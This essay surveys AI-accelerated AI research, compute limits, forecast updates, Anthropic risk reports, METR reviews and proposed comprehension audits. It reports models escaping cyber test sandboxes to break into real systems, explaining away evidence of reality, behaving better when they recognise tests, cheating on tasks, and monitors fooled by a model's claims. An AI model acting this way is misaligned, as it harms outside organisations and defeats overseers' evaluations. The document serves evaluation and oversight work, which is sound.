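AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million of them might achieve very little without chips for experiments. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were among those who argued in 2025 that this need would hold back an explosion, and Chan and colleagues also take the objection seriously.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, thinking and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an acceleration. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of compute used in frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra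 thinking achieves almost nothing without extra chips.

The two models differ on whether AI research needs ever-larger experiments, a question that researchers inside the companies could probably settle. If techniques that work on small models nearly always work on large ones, researchers can test ideas with little compute, and better software reduces the amount further. But if many techniques show their value only at full scale, researchers need the largest experiments, which grow with each generation of models. Whitfill and Wu had to construct their figures for research compute and wages from limited data, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

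Davidson argues that METR's assessment counts against the most extreme version of the objection, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in its training compute did not. He finds another version more plausible, in which a shortage of compute caps progress at several times its present pace. The assessment does not test that version, because such a cap would not have shown up yet. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

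### Work that stays with people

Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of how much human work would hold back the rest. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. As before, speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the whole would never go more than 5 times faster, because people would still need the time they always took for the remaining fifth.

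Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks, but people adapt when part of their work becomes much easier. A researcher who can run fifty experiments overnight has less need to think hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model allows for some of this. Under his formula and his assumption about how well tasks can replace each other, automating 80% of tasks could raise research output to at most about 62 times its old level, compared with 5 times under Amdahl's law. Reaching that limit would take practically unlimited computing power, but the gap between the two limits shows how much the answer depends on an assumption that few people have tested.

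A better reply is that the human share may not stay at a fifth. If AI took over half of the remaining human work, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 5 times to 10 times. Anthropic suggests that research taste, the judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust, might be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves.

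But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This fits Salvaggio's argument that much of the recent progress comes from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, as it can for many tasks in code and mathematics. No program can check which research question to ask next, so there is less reason to expect the same rate of improvement in choosing questions.

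### What AI researchers think

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger put these questions to 25 people who work on AI: seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. They reported the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

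Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other risk. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it. Twenty people gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, and half of them expected companies to keep such models for internal use, which would leave outsiders with less evidence of how fast AI was advancing.

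Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Doubts about explosive growth were much more common. People gave technical reasons for it to fall short in 16 interviews, mentioning compute in 11 and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One researcher at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing view", since AI was already contributing and the change seemed gradual.

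Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen similar objections fail before, while sceptics said the companies had investors to impress. Both explanations could be right. A professor in China said people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. That would matter for any agreement that depends on a shared sense of danger.

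The study is better evidence of what worries well-informed people than of how many AI researchers share the worry. The team invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The team found some of the invitees by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

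### The forecast change of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Its members later came to expect this to take longer, then began shifting back toward earlier dates. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, made little change to the forecasts.

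On 10 November, five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team in the world without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything.

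Their main reason was METR's assessment, which they took to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
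| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures. If those are wrong, most of the dates will be wrong too. The last method has the further weakness that its model gave very little probability to what METR found, so the forecasters are relying on the model's least likely runs. They say they could not establish why the model was wrong. Most of the other methods assume no further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late.

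Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the staff figures. He had used a sevenfold speed-up in his own earlier analysis of METR's results. By his calculation, a speed-up that large implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

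That comparison is less damaging than it seems, because OpenAI asked what people would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful. The answer therefore leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Still, that omission seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 7.

His other main objection is that an AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to excel in other fields, such as medicine or diplomacy. METR's assessment contains no evidence on that, so someone who expected a long delay between AI research and other fields has no reason to change their mind. The objection weakens the forecast about experts in every field much more than the one about AI researchers.

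Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real-world work tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The figures implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long for both. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious problem for anyone extending benchmark trends than a constant gap, which would only delay the forecasts.

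Others were more alarmed than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Davidson was more cautious, writing that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way". His position seems closest to the evidence, because METR's findings are a good reason to expect automated research sooner but much weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

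### Telling a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain

A year or two of fast progress would not show whether AI-driven research would keep accelerating. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, the feedback loop fades, but coding agents that tripled research effort in one step would still make progress 2.4 times as fast at first. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, and growth would return to its old rate after about six doublings. If a doubling used to take nine months, that would take almost three years. For most of that time, anyone comparing progress with the old trend would see an acceleration.

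A better sign is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, after allowing for extra chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. Without the spending breakdown, a company that had only bought more chips would look like one whose AI was improving itself. If the gain in research productivity per point of capability stayed above 15% for several generations of models, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop, whereas a brief rise followed by a fall would suggest a one-time gain.

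Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would show whether human work was becoming the limit on progress. If researchers spent nearly all their time choosing problems and checking results, and AI took over none of that work from year to year, progress would be approaching the kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes. If AI also took over those tasks and the results were still sound, the limit would keep rising.

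Comparing companies provides another test. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted a training method that OpenAI already had, its progress should slow again once the method's benefits run out. If the cause was a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, every company with similarly good AI and enough chips should speed up too, and the gains should appear in messy real-world work as well as on benchmarks.

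Companies could learn more by running trials on their own teams than by waiting. A company could give randomly chosen teams last year's model for a month, or halve the number of chips they can use for experiments, and measure how much less they achieved. Withholding only the newest model would avoid the trouble METR had in finding developers willing to work without AI, and cutting chips would directly test whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

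## Carrying out a risk assessment and finding where it falls behind

Assessors have to reach a conclusion about each model before a more capable one replaces it, whether AI-driven research keeps accelerating or settles at its new pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a useful example for following the steps of an assessment. It runs to 186 pages and covers models up to mid-July, and METR has reviewed two of its main parts. It came out two weeks after Anthropic disclosed a series of accidents that the company's own testing had not predicted.

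### Naming the threat

The report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developers or users did not intend, for instance by cheating on a task or undermining a safety check. No single test can rule it out, so Anthropic breaks the question into eight claims and argues for each. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

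Separate claims make it easier for a reviewer to find the weak point, but the list may be incomplete. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its "threat modeling is sufficient". In its previous report, from February, the company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR objected that this argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of the work. Six months later METR found that kind of acceleration at Anthropic.

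According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. A threat noticed just after one report may therefore go months without a full analysis.

### Finding tests that are hard enough

Assessors can run existing tests quickly. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days. Writing new tests takes longer. A good task has to be hard, possible to score, and familiar enough that assessors know how long it takes a person. To time three people on a 40-hour task, an assessor has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work before testing any model.

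Models have been solving hard tasks faster than assessors can write them. Mythos Preview had already come close to the limit of what METR could measure. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

To rule out a danger, an assessor needs to see the model fail at something easier than the dangerous task. If the model passes nearly everything, the test shows only a minimum level of ability. METR had to rely on other evidence, including past trends, some information from Anthropic, and the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends much more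 on judgement than one based on a failed test would.

Anthropic had the same difficulty. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, and it kept its estimate of that risk at "low" with less conviction than before. METR had not solved the problem by late November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

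Old tests also end up in models' training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a set that METR draws on for its time horizon measurements, have public solutions. Models have almost certainly seen these solutions in training, but it is unclear how many of the affected tasks METR used.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because of poor tools, too little compute or confusing instructions, so assessors have to work to draw out its best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. It is hard to know when to stop, since another week of effort might always reveal more.

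Outsiders are at a disadvantage here. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies can run their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public can. The figure is rough, but even a much smaller difference would mean that outside tests understate what a model can do for the company that owns it. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

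A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to check the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs of this. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though it found many cases of cheating. The check works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything relevant.

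### Tests that reached real systems

To measure what a model can do, assessors usually switch off the safeguards that would stop it. In a cybersecurity test, they ask a capable model with no filters to break into something, usually in a capture-the-flag exercise, where it has to retrieve a secret from a machine on a simulated network. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside that network.

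On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

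Anthropic went public a week after it started looking. But the earliest of these cases dated from April, so about three months had passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The instructions also did not limit where the models could look for the secret. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have found the error sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them.

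In August, while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found test runs that the first search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its account on 4 August and no longer leaves access on by default. Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, more than eleven weeks later.

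Companies have not always disclosed incidents promptly. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, and that the company seems to have known for many months before the public heard about it in September.

Early explanations have been unreliable too. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view in September, after more analysis showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and it regretted having relied on the models' own statements. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that the Hugging Face case was also much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They campaign against building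 superhuman AI, so they are not neutral, but they cite an investigation that METR published in late August.

Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. When the company later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so even one run of such a test would probably have exposed the problem. But nobody had thought to test a model on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

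### What results mean outside the test

These accidents illustrate the evaluation gap between test results and real use. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable pre-release testing had become harder, partly because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

The gap can lead an assessment to overstate or understate what a model can do. Benchmarks overstated what models could do in real work at OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic's checks on Mythos 5 understated the harm it could do. An assessor therefore can't correct for the gap by adjusting every result in the same direction.

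If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests does not correct the result. Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Assessors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4%. If the model treats real work like an unrecognised test, the true rate is 10%, and a thousand more runs will only make the assessors more confident in the 4% figure.

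It is also hard to tell whether a new model has really improved. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took the harmful action about 30% of the time instead of 80%, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true, so they may have judged the situation correctly, or may have been making the same excuse as Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Either would produce the same score.

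Assessors can learn more by changing the evidence a model sees and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These experiments help explain why a model acted as it did, which a score alone cannot do, but studying even a handful of cases takes weeks.

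In March, METR (2026) raised the concern that Opus 4.6's ability to recognize tests had weakened Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by the model. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its August report and concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

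### Three outside reviews

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a company has missed or has reason to overlook. METR's review of the sabotage report came out 29 days after the version METR first examined. Its two reviews of the August risk report came out almost ten and twelve weeks after the report did.

METR's May review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed in the end because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but people were already using the model before there was good evidence for that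 conclusion.

In October, METR reviewed the August report's case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

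The review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators much wider access.

The review of 5 November drew on METR's long study inside Anthropic. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who read METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare, but this one reached the public 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned.

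METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but doubted that Anthropic had shown this or had noticed how close it was to its own threshold. Three reviews of one company are too few to establish how often such reports are wrong, but they suggest that readers should check separately whether a conclusion is right and whether the evidence would have revealed a mistake.

### Deciding while a model is already in use

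The last step is a decision, and the company that built the model usually makes it. After the accidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". These words have no agreed numerical meaning, so an outsider can't easily say what evidence would have moved the estimate to "moderate" or what would have followed. Cotra complains more broadly that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report. The revision may have been an improvement, but a threshold is a weaker commitment if the company can change it between assessments.

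By the time a company reports its decision, its staff may have been using the model for weeks. The August report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reported that employees were already using it heavily for tasks including writing software and producing training data. Anthropic has a review process before internal use, so someone may have checked Model 2, but outsiders learned of it only after it had begun contributing to the company's research.

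Internal use carries its own risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

Governments have so far found it easier to delay a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model first. The request gave officials time before the public launch on 9 July, but it did not stop OpenAI from using the model itself.

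### How far the next models get ahead

METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 2.5 months. Suppose that a thorough assessment of a single model takes the same time. If *d* is the number of months in which time horizons double, then models at the end of an assessment lasting *t* months are ahead of the assessed model by a factor of

2^(t/d).

When the assessment ends, the model's successors can do tasks about 1.6 times as long if task length doubles every four months, or about 1.3 times as long if it doubles every seven months. If the model could do 16-hour tasks at the start, its successors could do tasks of about 25 or 21 hours, respectively.

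The calculation assumes that progress is smooth, that the assessed model was the company's best when work began, and that time horizon is a fair measure of what assessors care about. Models arrive in steps, so the difference might be zero one week and much larger the next. If the company was already using a better model internally, the assessors would start out behind. A longer time horizon also does not translate directly into danger, since even a small gain could be enough for a harmful task, and a large one might make no difference.

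The faster rate is a reasonable assumption because METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. The table applies both rates to the time some recent work took.

| Work | Time taken | Lead if time horizons double every 4 months | Lead if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6x | 1.3x |
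| METR's pilot study of agents inside four companies | 13 weeks | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| From the July models to METR's November review | 16 weeks | 1.9x | 1.4x |

The pilot in the second row, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), looked at how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. METR gathered evidence for four weeks from mid-February and published in mid-May, so most of the delay came after the assessment window closed.

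A lead of 1.6 is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 times the bottom. Halving the time for an assessment would cut the lead from about 1.6 to 1.2, but assessors would probably gain more from better tests. The lag is still worse than ordinary measurement error in one way, because it always makes the latest models look less capable than they are.

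### Assessing continuously or ahead of need

Assessors don't have to start from scratch with each model. They could test continuously during training and use, or show in advance that models will be safe up to a level of ability higher than today's. A company that did this well could release a new model as soon as it had confirmed that the model did not exceed that level.

The size of the safety margin depends on the assessment schedule. If a company starts an eleven-week assessment every four months, its latest finished assessment can be of a model that was new six and a half months earlier. To cover the models that appear in the meantime, that assessment's conclusion would have to hold for time horizons about 3.1 times as long at the faster rate, or 1.9 times at the slower one. Assessors would therefore need tasks well beyond the reach of current models, but they are already short of tasks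 hard enough to test those models.

Companies and assessors have tried to assess future models in advance. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By February 2026 Anthropic had written a new report for Opus 4.6. METR's assessment of GPT-5 also considered "near-future models", but METR expected that extending the method to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

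A margin is useful only if assessors can predict roughly how fast models will improve. METR's tests in June suggested that Mythos 5 was close to the existing trend, which is some evidence that forecasts can hold for one generation. By the autumn, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz says its team had not expected. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement will produce a sudden jump.

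The evidence for continuous monitoring is somewhat better. Anthropic ran its newer monitoring systems on the records of its accidents. Those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation as true. The results are encouraging for live blocking, but Anthropic tested the monitors only on accidents it already knew about. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses, which forced Anthropic to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

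## Keeping people able to understand and check AI-written research

A monitor can block an agent's dangerous actions, but people also need to know whether the agent's research is sound. If an agent writes the code that trains the next model, a mistake in that code can carry over into the model, where it is hard to correct and may be impossible to find. People will catch such mistakes only if some of them still understand the agent's work.

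### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's code for errors. The oversight gap is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved, so a company with plenty of skilled reviewers can still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

Automating research increases the need for oversight because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions in a day than people do. Agents may also make more errors than people, or cheat on their tasks. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next training run could bring a bigger jump in ability than training runs do today.

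Human oversight of AI-written research may weaken. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to review the work. Those who remain write less code themselves and gradually lose the detailed knowledge that helps them notice errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

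Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave complete logs of what they did, which human researchers rarely do, and a company can monitor an agent more constantly than any employee would accept. Automated checkers may become cheaper and better than human ones. Agents also free up researchers' time, although Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might spend it making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

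Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. In the definition Bodkin and colleagues quote, "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. But people can approve work they don't understand, so the figure doesn't show how much oversight Anthropic achieves.

### What a company could measure

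Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. These seven are the most useful for oversight:

| Metric | What the company records | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage drills | How often its checks catch an AI that staff have told to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its systems | Whether the checks could stop a hostile agent |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as starting a training run, and who checked its contribution | Whether people still make the most important choices |
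| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI's work | How much checking people really do |
| Defects by level of review | The share of AI-written work with faults, and how long people took to find them | Whether the oversight gap is growing |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
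| Research staff | Numbers and seniority in each team | Whether enough people remain to do the checking |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | How much authority the company has handed over |

A permission list is easy to compile, and a company could start one almost at once. Tracking defects takes the most work but measures the gap most directly. However, companies probably review their riskiest changes most closely, so closely reviewed work could have more faults than unreviewed work even if review helps. A company could avoid this problem by choosing some changes at random for closer review and comparing them with the rest.

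Sabotage drills test whether the checks work, but not whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to. Counting real incidents helps measure that, but the count includes only attempts that somebody notices, so a rise could mean worse behaviour or better detection. A company that also runs drills could tell these apart more easily. If it catches a steady share of the drills while real incidents rise, behaviour has probably got worse.

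Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics comes with a level at which a company has to stop. Their own proposal includes such a level.

### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it. The piece, which Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, might be a new training recipe or a finished experiment. It may include the work of hundreds of agents, but whoever directed them and accepted the result has to answer for all of it. The audit goes as follows:

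1. Auditors from outside the company spend months inside it, learning its systems and following its projects.
2. They choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers comment less.
3. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI for this, but they must understand the work well enough to question people about it.
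4. They call a meeting at short notice. The team proposes who should attend, and the auditors can require others to come.
5. For up to about ninety minutes, the team answers questions aloud. People may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or to compose an answer.
6. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal to a review board.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. The pause lasts until the team has shown that it understands the work, even if it appeals. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

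The audit requires the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the research was done. The team must also be familiar with the main findings and the analysis of results. It does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what experts can currently explain, which is limited. No single person has to know everything, but someone present must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

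Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case, which they drafted with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, ranks them and passes the best to other teams. The team leader describes the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails. The usual checks had missed the error, as reviewers had approved every change and all the automated tests had passed.

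### Review in open-source AI projects

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues studied whether human review is weakening in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The data covered 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. By the end, at least 17% of submitted changes carried traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's label. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

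The median regular contributor submitted 6,260 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers mostly kept up, in the sense that another person still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but that difference disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of contributors.

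The review rate fell much further for accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Part of that fall came from new projects entering the data, since the rate was around 40% among projects active throughout. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so they can't tell how much of the work AI did.

In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.82 on changes with no sign of AI and 1.44 on changes with AI, which Bodkin and colleagues take as a sign of declining attention. But the average reviewed change also grew, from about 370 lines to 640. Their monthly figures imply that, excluding the bulk accounts, comments per reviewed change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because changes got longer. If AI pads its code, longer changes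 may not need many more comments, and the loss of attention is nearer a quarter. But reviewers are now covering much more with fewer comments if the extra lines matter.

### Costs, gaming and what understanding can't guarantee

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors would work full-time for three months and complete 22 audits. Not counting auditor training and access setup, this would take about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours, or about 45 and seven per audit. A frontier company could easily afford that. Finding auditors would be harder, because they need to know as much as the researchers they question without depending on the company for their income. A halt could also cost a company far more than the audit, so the company would have a strong motive to press for an easy standard.

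If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 22 audits, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 90% if one contribution in ten would fail, and 68% if one in twenty would. A pilot without failures would therefore be only mildly reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues concede that such a result could also mean the audit doesn't detect poor understanding. A pilot could check for this by asking a few people to present work they hadn't done and seeing whether the auditors noticed.

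Teams might cram for the audit meeting. Short notice, follow-up questions and requests for records from the time of the work make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews, so that people have less reason to bluff. A manager might respond by making one person on each project learn it thoroughly. That would be a good outcome if the person did so before approving the work, but doing it afterwards would be gaming the audit.

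People can understand their work and still be wrong. In another invented case, an engineer sees a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. She passes the audit because she can explain what she did, even though she can't justify leaving out the first result. The auditors recommend more rigour but have no power to stop the work. A team could also pass on every aspect of a training run that produced a dangerous model, since nobody has to explain the model's behaviour.

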